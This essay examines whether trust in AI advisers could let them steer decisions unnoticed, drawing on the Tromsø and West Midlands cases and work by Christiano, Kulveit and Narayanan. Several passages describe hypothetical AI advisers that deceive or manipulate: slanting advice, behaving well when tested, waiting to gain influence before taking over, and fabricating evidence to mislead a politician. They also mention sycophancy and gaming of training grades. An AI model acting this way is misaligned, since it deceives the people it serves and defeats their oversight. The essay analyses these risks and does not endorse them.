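# Could reliance on AI advice let machines steer important decisions unnoticed?

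## What the question asks and the terms it needs

People have relied on calculators, computers and autopilots for decades, and most do not rework the results by hand. They are now extending that habit to a different kind of answer, which comes from AI advisers. An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends, ranks, summarises or analyses for a person who then makes a decision. The question is whether trusting AI advisers in the same way could let them determine important decisions while the people in charge believe they are deciding.

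### A proposal from Tromsø

Tromsø, a municipality in northern Norway, came fairly close to such a case. On 18 February 2025 its municipal director, who heads the administration, sent out for consultation a plan to reorganise the schools and kindergartens, which would have closed eight schools. The plan rested on a document called the knowledge base. Utdanningsnytt's *The school scandal in Tromsø* (2025) reports that only seven of the 18 entries in the document's source list could be traced. One of the missing works was a 2018 book on school quality, attributed to a professor of education who had written no such book.

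The references came from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The local newspaper iTromsø fought for months to get the chat logs. Giske, Skog and colleagues (2026) report in *Skolen min*, based on those logs, that ChatGPT generated the text and that the project leader told the chatbot not to quality-check the wording or the sources. The municipal director gave a milder account, saying that people wrote the document with AI as an aid.

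The municipality hired the consultancy PwC to find out how it got past everyone. PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025) gives rather ordinary reasons. The project had too few people who knew schools, and the writers each checked their own text. The director received the documents on a Friday, the project team presented them to the heads of the municipal units on the Monday, and the consultation opened on the Tuesday.

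In Tromsø the adviser supplied wording and literature, while officials collected pupil numbers and building surveys. Suppose the adviser had supplied those as well. It picks the figures, proposes the method for ranking the schools and writes up the result. The director reads it over a weekend and signs. The director has formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but it is much less clear who or what has real authority, meaning control over the outcome.

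That signature can affect people's legal rights. Since February 2026, British data protection law has given people specific rights, including the right to contest the outcome, when a significant decision about them rests solely on automated processing. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains that these rights do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the result. The public authority remains legally responsible. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on such a system should therefore have to consider whether the system is reliable, as well as the facts of the case.

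### Four links

For an AI adviser to settle the director's decision unnoticed, four things have to be true together:

1. The director relies on the adviser, taking its output without doing the work again.
2. The adviser has a lean, an option that it tends to favour, whatever the cause.
3. The lean changes what the director decides. This is steering, whether or not anyone or anything intends it.
4. Nobody notices.

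If any one of these conditions fails, the claim fails for that decision. A report that nobody reads cannot steer the decision, and neither can advice that favours the option the director would have picked anyway. If steering is discovered early enough, it causes a scandal, but the municipality can start again.

All four links have to hold, so the chance of the full chain is the chance of reliance, times the chance of a lean given reliance, and so on. If each link held seven times in ten, given the ones before it, the full chain would hold about one time in four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). But even a small chance per decision is a concern if the same adviser, with the same lean, serves thousands of offices. The links also affect one another. Heavy reliance, for example, makes a person less likely to notice a lean, because they have stopped checking the advice.

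The municipality of Tromsø relied on AI, but this did not go unnoticed, because staff at the university found the false references about five weeks after publication. It is harder to tell whether the AI changed the proposal. PwC concluded that it did not, because the municipal council had already resolved in October 2021 to have fewer and larger schools. That resolution explains the plan's direction better than its details, since it did not name the eight schools to close. PwC also found that the plan did not show how the officials had weighed the council's principles. One of the stories that Giske and colleagues list from the chat logs has a headline reporting that the municipality had asked ChatGPT which schools could close.

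Officials who ask ChatGPT for advice don't necessarily follow it, and PwC, which had received the logs, saw no sign that AI had altered the content. That conclusion may well be right, but to be sure we would need to know what the same officials would have proposed without ChatGPT, and nobody tested that. Anyone trying to show that advice did or did not change a decision will face the same problem.

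### Automation bias, its two errors, and overreliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. An official shows this bias by reading only a machine's one-page summary of a long interview when the transcript is also on the desk.

The standard way to classify the resulting errors comes from cockpit research. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, separates errors of omission from errors of commission. An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, when the driver was watching a film and the system failed to pick out a white trailer against a bright sky. A commission error occurs when someone follows machine advice that is wrong. The same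 paper describes how people at the British Post Office accepted the output of a faulty accounting system, which was not AI, despite substantial evidence against it, leading to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters.

The two errors call for different kinds of care. A commission error appears in the text, where the reader can question it and check it, for example by looking up a cited book. With an omission error, such as a summary of an asylum interview that leaves out the claimant's account of an arrest, the official has to look for something the summary never mentions.

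Overreliance means following a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. For example, suppose a screening tool picks good candidates six times in ten, while a manager reading the files would pick good ones eight times in ten. A manager who accepts every candidate the tool proposes is overrelying on it.

Many writers treat this last idea as part of the first. Kahn and colleagues define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It is better to keep the two ideas separate, because a person can be right to skip the search for evidence.

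Suppose an adviser is correct 95 times in 100 and an official working alone is correct 80 times. Always following the adviser reduces the mistakes from twenty to five. An official who overrules it on a hunch will usually make matters worse, and rechecking everything takes time that other cases need. Relying on the adviser here is reasonable, and calling it overreliance would make the term meaningless. Skitka likewise accepts that automated aids are generally accurate and locates the problem in indiscriminate or inappropriate reliance. How often people follow machines that are wrong has to be measured, and the rates differ by task.

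High accuracy does not rule out steering. The same adviser, at 95 per cent accuracy, will get 50 of 1,000 asylum claims wrong. Those errors have no overall lean if 25 are wrongful refusals and 25 are wrongful grants, but they lean strongly towards refusal if all 50 are wrongful refusals, and accuracy is the same in both cases. Many important decisions also have no correct answer to score against. Two schools may be about equally good candidates for closure, and an adviser that always picks the rural one in such cases has a lean even though none of its choices is a mistake.

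### Where a lean comes from

The adviser may just be wrong. AI models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce convincing but unfounded statements, and Tromsø is not the only public body to have published some. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases of AI hallucinations embarrassing governments. A single mistake affects one decision, but it becomes a lean when the model repeats it every time someone asks the same thing, as when it keeps describing a country as safe because its information is old.

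Training also leaves default habits. Developers train a model towards a mathematical target, and Bengio and colleagues point out that the target often captures only part of what the developers intend. A model may learn to predict the next word of a text when the developers wanted a helpful and accurate product. One well-known habit is sycophancy, which means giving answers that match the user's stated preferences rather than the facts. The person asking then sets the direction of the lean. An official who opens with "we need to close some rural schools" may get a well-written case for closing them.

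Errors and habits don't require intention. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high will still lead some people to diet.

It can be hard to separate a machine's error from the wishes of its users. West Midlands Police, in England, recommended that no supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should get tickets for a match at Aston Villa. The intelligence behind the recommendation mentioned an earlier match against West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable told members of parliament that the invented match came from Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot (The Guardian, *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error*, 2026). But the police inspectorate also found that the recommendation was influenced by confirmation bias, the habit of reading new information as support for what one already believes (Jacques, *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation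 to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, 2026).

A lean can also be an operator's choice. The company that builds a system, or the agency that deploys it, writes standing instructions that can favour an option. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses one AI tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to search country policy. It has not published the prompts that govern the summaries, an omission that Open Rights Group criticises in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. Outsiders therefore cannot check those instructions for a lean, though the omission is not evidence of one.

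The system might also have an aim of its own, meaning a goal that came out of training, that nobody chose, and that the system pursues by slanting its advice. An aim could be harder for testers to find than a habit, because the system could fit its advice to what a particular official will accept and behave well when it detects a test. A habit shows up in much the same form whoever is looking, so testers who ask enough questions should find it.

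From the official's chair these causes may look identical. Each arrives as a recommendation for one option with sensible reasons attached.

### Who might notice

"Undetected" is vague unless we say who fails to detect the steering. The person advised, the institution they work for, or someone outside it might notice, and each sees quite different things.

The person advised sees the advice while it can still be refused, but sees only a few cases. A single recommendation to close a rural school looks like a judgement about that school. The institution can find a pattern across hundreds of recommendations if it keeps records and assigns someone to compare them. In Tromsø, someone asked in a comment on the working document whether AI had generated the sources. Nobody followed this up properly, partly because, according to PwC, no one person was responsible for quality control. Senior leaders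 also do not always know what tools their staff use. The chief constable of West Midlands told parliament that the force did not use AI and that the false match came from one person's Google search, but he later named Copilot as the source.

Outsiders include the people whom the decision affects, journalists, researchers, courts and auditors. In Tromsø, outsiders caught the fake references. University staff who were preparing a response to the consultation looked them up, and the press then pursued the story. The head of the education department left her post over the affair, according to Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø*. These errors were easy to catch because anyone with a library catalogue can check in minutes whether a book exists. The same check would have found nothing wrong if ChatGPT had cited only real studies but selected those that favour large schools.

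The asylum tools show how a system can leave all three observers with little evidence. Caseworkers read summaries that can omit or reframe what a claimant said. Home Office experts checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July 2026, according to Open Rights Group, and the ministry plans no independent audit. Claimants, who know best what they said in the interview, are not told that AI summarised it. Open Rights Group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, and its emphasis fits that aim, but it took its findings from ministers' answers and letters and from freedom of information responses. The findings establish that few people check the summaries, but not that the summaries systematically favour one outcome.

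### Three answers

People give three main answers to this question. The first is that AI advisers will become so much better informed than the people they advise that people will stop checking their advice, and control over important decisions will pass to machines whose biases nobody can see. The second is that people trust machines because the machines have proved reliable, and that where people trust them too much, the errors come to light and people correct them. The third is that steering could happen, but would come from the companies, officials and owners who choose what an AI adviser will favour.

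## The view that machines could come to decide unnoticed

The worry that people might hand their judgement to a machine without noticing is older than modern AI. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA had no knowledge of the subjects discussed. It looked for keywords in what the user typed and turned the sentence into a question or a prompt, so a remark about a mother might produce a request to hear more about the family.

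In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum describes how people responded to his program ELIZA. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists thought it could become an almost fully automatic form of therapy. Weizenbaum was startled that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

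The ELIZA episode shows how readily people credit a machine with understanding, but it is weak evidence about decisions, because no important decision rested on ELIZA's advice. In another chapter of the book, Weizenbaum argued that organisations already depended on large programs, meant to help people analyse and decide, that nobody fully understood any more. Even without an intelligent or hostile machine, people could then no longer say what rules produced a decision, and they dared not change the program much in case it stopped working.

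### Getting what you can measure

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, set out an influential modern version of the worry in *What failure looks like* (2019). He begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work, but someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice has no quick way to measure whether the help was any good. Similarly, a police force can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime.

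Machine learning is very good at improving a measured result by trial and error. Christiano expects it to widen the gap between the two kinds of goal as institutions put AI to work on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about. A proxy works well for a while and then stops tracking the real aim. In his scenario, police systems reduce complaints by hiding failures and discouraging people from complaining, and investors who want to do some good end up "surrounded by advisors who manipulate them into thinking they've had an impact".

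A municipality like Tromsø might choose among AI advisers by how often the council accepts their plans without a dispute. The chosen adviser would then lean towards plans that councillors accept, even though nobody chose that lean. Its plans might be good, or they might leave out whatever would have started an argument. The acceptance rate would be the same in both cases, so the municipality could mistake the lean for quality.

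Christiano grants that people will notice some of this and fix it by improving the proxies and banning the worst abuses. But he thinks the repair work will become too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people will pass it to systems that also learn by trial and error against some measure. In his scenario, people really do get richer in the meantime, the trouble resembles ordinary corporate lobbying, and countries that slow down fall behind. He thinks there may never be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

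That is a weaker claim than that nobody notices anything. In Christiano's story, many ordinary people vaguely sense that something has gone wrong, and some push for reform, but they cannot say what to reform. Informed people disagree about whether things are going badly at all.

By the time they agree, it may be too late to go back. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. At that point, he said, people would have no other way to get the work done, and almost everyone and everything doing it would oppose going back.

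The argument depends mainly on proxies becoming unreliable faster than people can repair them. Institutions chased bad measures long before AI, but they also have checks that prevent a misleading report from hiding some failures for long. People can see whether a bridge has collapsed, and parents know whether their child's school is still open. The argument is more convincing for the many important decisions whose results arrive late or never become clear, such as school reforms meant to improve children's lives.

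### A system that waits

Unlike the story so far, the second part of Christiano's essay includes some AI systems with an aim of their own, which is to gain influence.

Christiano does not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence, but on balance he finds it very plausible that they would appear by default. Developers keep whichever systems score well in training, and a system that sought influence would also score well, since that is how it gets deployed. Another reason to expect such systems is that influence would be useful for many different goals. However, training changes a system gradually, so it might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to seek influence effectively.

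Early on, the AI systems would be useful and look harmless. One of Christiano's examples is an AI adviser that makes "apparently-reasonable policy recommendations in order to be more widely consulted for advice". The systems' behaviour would change only when society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which leaders give an order and nothing happens, because they still have formal authority but real authority has moved elsewhere.

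The two stories need different evidence. If a proxy no longer matches its aim, the harm is already there, and someone who finds a better way to measure results can discover it. A waiting system may give excellent advice for years, so we cannot use a long record of good advice to distinguish it from an honest adviser. This also makes the second story hard to disprove, so we should be a little wary of it. It depends on whether training produces systems with such aims and whether those systems pass testing. Christiano fears that selecting systems that seem nice in tests mostly rewards seeming nice.

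At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported that month in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*. His worry is close to the one from 2019. He thinks that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. He gave no figure for "high", but in *My views on "doom"* (2023) he had put the chance that AI systems would take over at roughly 22 per cent. Both statements cover takeover by any route, so someone could accept them and still think that slanted advice to officials will play a small part.

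### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system ever plots and AI improves only gradually. They start by asking why economies and states serve people as well as they do.

Part of the answer is that people act deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other part is that institutions need people to do the work and the thinking, so they have to keep people reasonably well and willing. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas wanted to earn a living, and because you earned the money to pay them. We have never seen an economy without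 this dependence, so we tend not to notice how we benefit from it.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate and why. AI systems increasingly do both, so they could remove the need for human involvement.

Each step in the replacement makes sense to whoever takes it. A firm that insists on close human oversight will lose business to one that lets AI decide faster and at lower cost. Developers can copy a capable system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Young people may not train for work they expect machines to take, which would make the machines harder to do without.

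The trouble comes from these steps combined. As wages shrink, people lose power as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to respond to what its citizens want. Ordinarily people could use one institution to restrain another, for example by voting for laws that protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on influencing those laws and public opinion. The economy may grow fast throughout. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In the harsher outcome, people struggle to afford basic needs.

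The director who signs a school plan could be part of this process even if the AI adviser had no bias. Everyone can see an office adopt an AI system, but nobody has the job of tracking adoption across all offices. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. They also say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

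Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends most on the claim that institutions have stayed in line with human interests *only* because they needed human participation. Pensioners may be a counterexample. Most do no paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote and partly because other people care about them. If votes and affection can protect people whose labour nobody needs, the conclusion is less certain. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes also lose force once a state no longer depends on its citizens and can use AI to shape their opinions. That is possible, but it is a prediction about politics that does not follow from the economics. How fast AI is replacing people is a separate question, on which AI companies have begun to publish usage data.

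### Reasons to believe the adviser

These arguments barely cover the moment when a person reads a piece of advice and accepts it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay from early 2026, discusses that moment. Its main point is that officials will have good reasons of their own to believe the AI, whereas people tend to picture machine persuasion as a salesman's pitch that a sensible buyer can resist.

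It imagines a busy politician whose AI adviser has usually been right. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI falsely reports that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining the politician. Over a month, support for the claim comes from the chief of staff, a think-tank report and letters from constituents, all of which trace back in some way to the same AI. When the politician asks for opposing evidence, the AI supplies the weakest it can find. In this scenario, the politician was never going to try to catch the lie.

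The politician's reasons for believing the AI have little to do with the particular claim. The AI has a good record, colleagues trust it, and agreeing with it has helped the politician's career. Officials who check everything also work more slowly than rivals who don't. Relying on an accurate adviser is reasonable, so the argument doesn't require anyone to be foolish. The argument requires an AI that is trying to convince people of something false. The essay assumes such an AI, and also assumes that it beats people at every job they can do remotely.

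The best reply came from a commenter on the essay, who argued that politicians already depend on technical advisers who are often biased, for instance by exaggerating the threats that their own field studies. These advisers have a fair amount of influence, and politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, but this has not destroyed democracy. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause problems of about the same size, unless decision makers had to defer to them on nearly everything. That would happen if decision makers could no longer follow the issues even with help from rival advisers, and if taking the default option had become catastrophic.

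The essay's author answered that a human adviser can rarely reach many decision makers, and that politicians have so far done most of the thinking about whether their advisers were right. An AI that also summarises their documents and conversations would take over some of that thinking. The commenter then agreed that the temptation to defer to AI systems would be strong if they were as capable as the essay assumed, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for it.

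The two sides ended up fairly close, since both think the danger depends on whether the person in charge can still judge the advice. A second opinion helps with that only if it is independent, and the politician in the story had several opinions that all came from one source. The reply seems right about an official with independent advisers and time to hear them. Economists have formal models of whether advice can still sway a careful person who knows that the adviser may be biased.

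### How 272 experts rated it

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in AI risk to rate 24 risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which includes people delegating key decisions to AI systems.

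The experts placed loss of agency outside both the five most severe risks and the five they most often chose as top concerns. Its low ranking is not very reassuring, because the experts on average gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, even supposing that governments and organisations made practical, affordable efforts to reduce them. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. Only five risks stayed above 10 per cent on that assumption, and loss of agency was not one of them, so its chance was between 5 and 10 per cent. The chance for AI pursuing its own goals, which is closer to Christiano's second story, was 9 per cent.

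Some of the experts' comments resemble the arguments above. One expert put the chance of loss of agency causing a catastrophe at 10 per cent if nothing more is done, and cited gradual disempowerment. Another chose loss of agency as a top concern because it would be "highly neglected over the next 5 years", and expected people to depend so heavily on millions of AI agents that they could not switch them off to find out what was wrong.

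These figures may be too high or too low. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than good forecasters do. They also note that their scale of harms may suit sudden events, such as attacks, better than gradual social change. Five years is also a short time for the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The category includes people who feel disempowered or lose mental skills, as well as people whose decisions a machine has settled, so the rating is at best a rough guide to the narrower danger of unnoticed steering. The experts were more worried about AI concentrating power in the hands of the people and companies that own it. They gave that an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe without further precautions, and it appeared in both top-five lists.

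## The view that trust in machines is earned and errors come to light

Most of what people believe rests on other people's work. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but nobody could do it for all of them.

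Hardwig, a philosopher, argues that such beliefs can still be rational. Suppose a cancer researcher tells a patient that a drug does not work. The patient has not seen the studies and might not be able to follow them, but has good reasons to think that the researcher did the necessary work. Hardwig thinks these reasons are enough, even though they are about the researcher and not the drug. He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because patients who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs.

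Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team arrived at a given number in it. If physicists can rely on results they have not checked, a municipal director can presumably rely on a good AI adviser's forecast of pupil numbers.

But a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig points out that most footnotes are appeals to authority, and in Tromsø one of those appeals cited a book that didn't exist. Laypeople may also refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer or seems to be lying. Bias matters less among fellow experts, he adds, because they can test one another's arguments. So the director doesn't have to catch a biased adviser personally, as long as someone competent does.

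It is less clear how the director can tell who is an expert. Hardwig admits that a layperson will spot only the more obvious quacks, and that asking other experts just means depending on them too.

### Goldman's five tests

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) thinks a layperson can do somewhat better than that. He asks how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them, signs of self-interest or bias, and track records. He had human experts in mind, and this evidence works quite differently for an AI adviser.

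Novices usually can't judge the premises of an expert's argument, but they can watch a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other cannot, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of expertise, because people can be coached to give them. In a language model they are almost no evidence, since it writes fluently whether or not it is right. Seeing how it answers objections is still useful if someone other than the model raises them. The politician in the story about the disloyal adviser asked one AI to argue both sides, and the opposing arguments it gave were weak.

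To appraise someone's competence, people look at degrees and professional licences. The nearest equivalents for an AI model are its exam and benchmark scores. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor explain the problem with these scores in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of people taking the American bar exam. But the exam mostly tests knowledge of the subject, which is what language models are best at, and is a much weaker test of the ability to practise law. A human who passes has usually learned the other skills too, but we can't assume that a model has.

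Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI adviser is not paid, but its maker and operator have interests that an official can look into. However, checking for motives would miss a habit left over from training.

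Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice who can't answer the questions seems unable to judge an expert's answers, but he replies that some answers become easy to check later. Only an expert can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. Similarly, a person who knows nothing about air conditioning can tell whether a repaired unit works.

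AI advisers could do very well on this test, better than most human experts, because they answer so many questions and an institution can log every answer. An average score is not quite enough, because the official also needs to know whether the next answer will be bad. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan helped write a paper proposing that developers measure AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability lags behind.

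The more serious problem is that the answers to many important questions can never be checked. Nobody will ever see how the pupils would have done if the municipality had closed a different school. People may trust an AI adviser on such questions because it did well on questions whose answers could be checked. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between how AI performs on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. A good record on pupil forecasts is still some evidence about the rest of a school plan, but how much depends on how similar the two tasks are.

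A machine's good record can also do harm. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay whose byline also credits three AI tools, Stein argues that people learn to stop checking a machine that is usually right, so they miss its remaining errors. He imagines a hiring manager who lets AI rank the applicants, reads fewer applications each year and gradually forgets what a strong candidate looks like.

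One reply is that less checking can still mean fewer mistakes overall, if the machine is much better than the person. Another is that in Stein's own example, satellite navigation, the maps improved and drivers learned when to doubt them. But a driver who has taken a wrong turn finds out within minutes, while the hiring manager never meets the good candidates whom the AI ranked last, and so can't learn about that kind of error from experience.

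### What agreement between models is worth

An official who doubts one AI adviser can easily ask another, but a matching answer may not confirm the first. Goldman illustrates why with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even if the guru is usually right, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

The reason is a matter of probability. Take the claim that closing a certain school would save money. When one adviser endorses the claim, the official should multiply the odds that it is true by this ratio:

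P(first endorses it, if true) ÷ P(first endorses it, if false)

When a second adviser endorses it too, the official should multiply the odds again, by a different ratio:

P(second endorses it, given that the first did, if true) ÷ P(second endorses it, given that the first did, if false)

If the second adviser always copies the first, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so the odds don't change. The ratio is also 1 if the second adviser agrees with the first 80 per cent of the time whether the claim is true or false.

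Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each adviser endorses 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. One endorsement makes the claim 80 per cent likely to be true, and a second, independent one raises that to 94 per cent. But if the advisers share some blind spots, so that the second agrees 90 per cent of the time when the first endorses a true claim and 60 per cent of the time when the first endorses a false one, the second endorsement raises the probability only to 86 per cent. Both cases look the same to the official, who sees two endorsements in each.

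The best objection to relying on agreement among AI models is that the models may not be independent. Developers train rival models on much of the same public text, using similar methods, so we should expect them to share some mistakes. Two copies of the same model are even less independent, more like a guru and a follower who repeats the guru's views. An official can't tell from the answers alone how independent the models are.

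A defender can answer that human experts share textbooks and teachers too. Goldman says this kind of dependence is widespread, but he doesn't conclude that a consensus of scientists is worthless. Partial independence has some value, and an institution can increase it by giving the second adviser the raw figures instead of the first adviser's report, or by asking it to look for flaws in the first adviser's reasoning. Goldman counts agreement as extra evidence when the second expert has considered objections that the first never did. Asking someone who knows the school also helps.

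I find this reply convincing when someone has taken trouble over the second opinion, but not when they have just pasted the same question into two chatbots. In that case, disagreement is more useful than agreement, because if two similar models give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong and the official knows to look further.

### AI as normal technology

The point about the bar exam is part of Narayanan and Kapoor's larger argument that AI is a "normal" technology, something like electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do it. They later clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

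"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing AI methods from building products and from people adopting those products. Methods can improve quickly, but adoption has to wait for organisations to change. Electricity, for example, did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines.

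Where mistakes can do serious harm, adoption is slower still. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Such caution is justified. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions were partly based on the doctors' own conclusions. That fault came to light, but only after hospitals had the tool.

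If this view is right, nobody will hand important decisions to an AI system until it has done well at less important ones. But that caution applies to systems that institutions choose to buy. Output from ChatGPT got into the Tromsø plan, and output from Copilot into the West Midlands intelligence, because staff simply opened the tools and used them. Defenders of the view can reply that both errors came to light and that institutions learn from such episodes. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules included circuit breakers that halt trading.

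Another part of the argument concerns power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. *AI as Normal Technology* accepts that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but denies that capability has to turn into power, and focuses on preventing it from doing so. The title of The Ezra Klein Show's interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), is a fair summary.

Advice is a hard case for this view, because an adviser can gain real authority without anyone granting it access to anything. A critical post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, describes another interview, in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most or all of their big decisions. If that account is accurate, the future he considers normal looks a lot like the one Christiano fears, except that the executives could still take the decisions back. Narayanan and Kapoor also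 predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. That may well be true, but it doesn't cover decisions where the person deciding has nothing personal to lose, such as a director closing the wrong school.

### Control without understanding the system

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if a person had to approve every output, they would end up approving without checking, or the system would lose to a less safe competitor. They prefer other controls, including regular audits, monitoring for unexpected behaviour, limits on the data and tools a system can reach, and designs that make its actions reversible. People can use all of these without understanding how the model works inside.

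Some safeguards suit machines that act better than machines that advise. A circuit breaker can stop a trading program, but no automatic check catches a slanted paragraph about a school. Audits and reversibility are easier to apply to advice. A municipality can compare an adviser's recommendations for rural and urban schools, and it can keep an empty school building for a year before selling it.

An AI adviser might behave well only until it has enough influence to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem. Testers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help, and institutions have further safeguards if the testers fail. This answers the claim that nobody could ever catch such a system, but leaves open how often testers or institutions would catch one.

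They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, objects that nobody has explained why AI could not do that job as well. The 2025 essay partly answers this by arguing that handing over whole tasks makes a system harder to follow and so riskier, and that the risk will discourage people from giving up too much control. But this only works if people notice the risk.

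Narayanan and Kapoor kept the framework in 2026, with qualifications. In a July keynote to a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI taking over AI research and improving itself. In November, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that institutions are an important source of stability but also "need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose". This is a significant concession, because the view depends on institutions catching errors, which the municipality of Tromsø did not do.

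### Who gains from exposing a slanted adviser

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that market forces, alongside institutions, are a major safeguard, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Its main example is self-driving cars. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think that poor safety helped cause these commercial failures.

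The argument also extends to AI advisers. A company that finds a bias in a competitor's model has a reason to tell customers, and a journalist has a reason to report it. A family whose school is closing has a reason to challenge the decision, and a court may be able to make the authority produce its records. None of them has to be impartial, and only one has to expose the bias. A bias repeated across thousands of offices also leaves thousands of examples to find. A rival can ask the same model the same question again, which is hard to do with a human adviser who remembers being asked.

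Narayanan and Kapoor themselves supply the best counter-example, which is social media. Those companies also compete, and competition from TikTok pushed the others to rely more on recommendation algorithms. People can usually trace the harm from a car crash to the product, but researchers still argue about whether feeds make people unhappy or angry. Harm from a slanted adviser would also be hard to trace, because people might have made the same decision anyway. Customers may also prefer a model that agrees with them, and then competition would reward sycophancy. Litigants have a more basic difficulty if, like the asylum claimants in Britain, they don't know that AI was involved.

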